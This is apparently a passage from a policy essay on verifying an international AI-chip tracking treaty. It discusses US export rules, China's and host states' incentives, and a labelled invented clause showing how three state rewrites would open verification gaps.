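National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share resources or workloads. Most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if monthly reports list the parties, destination, product, quantity and processing performance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar licence requirement with a different exemption. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

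The rule would make a treaty easier in some ways. Companies will already be collecting much of the information that a chip register needs. Treaty drafters could also reuse the provision on linked data centres, which would stop an operator from avoiding a threshold by dividing one cluster between several buildings.

But these reports go to Washington and are meant to restrict China. A treaty register with serial numbers could reveal chips that reached China illegally. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes one suspected route, through the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International. Beijing would therefore probably try to delete the serial numbers or forbid the United States to use the register for export enforcement. Washington would dislike promising to ignore evidence of smuggling. The two might agree to protect chips declared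 in each country's first report, but not chips that arrive later.

Host states would be under pressure whether or not data centres' customers were identified. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company without the necessary authorisation. If Malaysia names that customer in a treaty declaration, it gives American officials evidence they could use to block the operator's next delivery. If the operator refuses to identify its customers, American suppliers must presume that the use is prohibited, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. This information would be useful in a treaty declaration but would not show who uses the chips.

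If a tracking treaty were in force, China might respond to the next American restriction by suspending its declarations, as Iran did with its provisional protocol after sanctions returned. The treaty could state that a trade dispute does not suspend declarations or inspections. China could still suspend them, but doing so would clearly breach the treaty. Export controls also give China a reason to buy more domestically made chips, and a tracking system based on Taiwanese and South Korean factories would miss those chips.

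### Illustration: one clause, three rewrites

The following clause, states and figures are invented. The calculations again assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

> Within 60 days of entry into force, each Party shall declare every site in its territory that holds more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and shall update the declaration every 90 days. Each declaration shall give the site's location and owner; the type, number and serial numbers of the chips; and every customer using more than a tenth of them. The Technical Body may inspect any such site on 24 hours' notice.

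| State | Rewrite | Main cost to verification | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with large military data centres | Adds "except where the Party considers that a declaration would harm its national security" | An undeclared site is no longer evidence of a breach | List every site and its power supply; shield military work; cap exempt chips |
| B, host of foreign-owned data centres | Replaces "in its territory" with "owned by its nationals" and deletes the customers | Foreign-owned sites and large renters disappear | Declare by territory; give each customer the same code at every site |
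| C, with few chips | Adds "A Party with fewer than 20,000 H100-equivalents may postpone this obligation" | Nobody can check whether the state still qualifies | Require a short first report, notice of construction plans and a right to inspect |

State A has two million chips and uses its exception for 200,000 of them. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. A rival's satellites might find the building, but the rival would have no basis to complain because State A can say it lawfully left the site off the list. If the parties capped exempt chips at 20,000, the same run would take about four years. The cap would still not stop smaller runs, since 20,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. The cap therefore suits a treaty with a high training limit much better than one with a limit as low as MIRI's.

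State B hosts 400,000 chips, of which foreign companies own 300,000. Its rewrite removes those 300,000 from its declaration. The owners' governments don't have to declare them either, because the original clause covers only sites in a party's own territory. Deleting the customer list also prevents inspectors from seeing that one developer is renting capacity at ten sites. With customer codes, inspectors could add up the developer's total without learning its name, and the Technical Body could ask for the name if the total passed a threshold.

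State C has 3,000 chips and wants to avoid the paperwork. Under its rewrite of the clause, it could acquire almost 17,000 more before it had to declare anything, and 20,000 chips can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. If fifty states used the same exemption, almost a million chips could be missing from the register. A one-page report from each state would take little work and give inspectors a figure to check.

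The rewrites are more dangerous together, because a developer from State A could put a large cluster in State B, which no longer declares foreign-owned sites, and train a model there without either government breaking its version of the clause. The Technical Body should therefore compare the proposed changes before any takes effect, and check that for each large site, at least one party still has to declare it.
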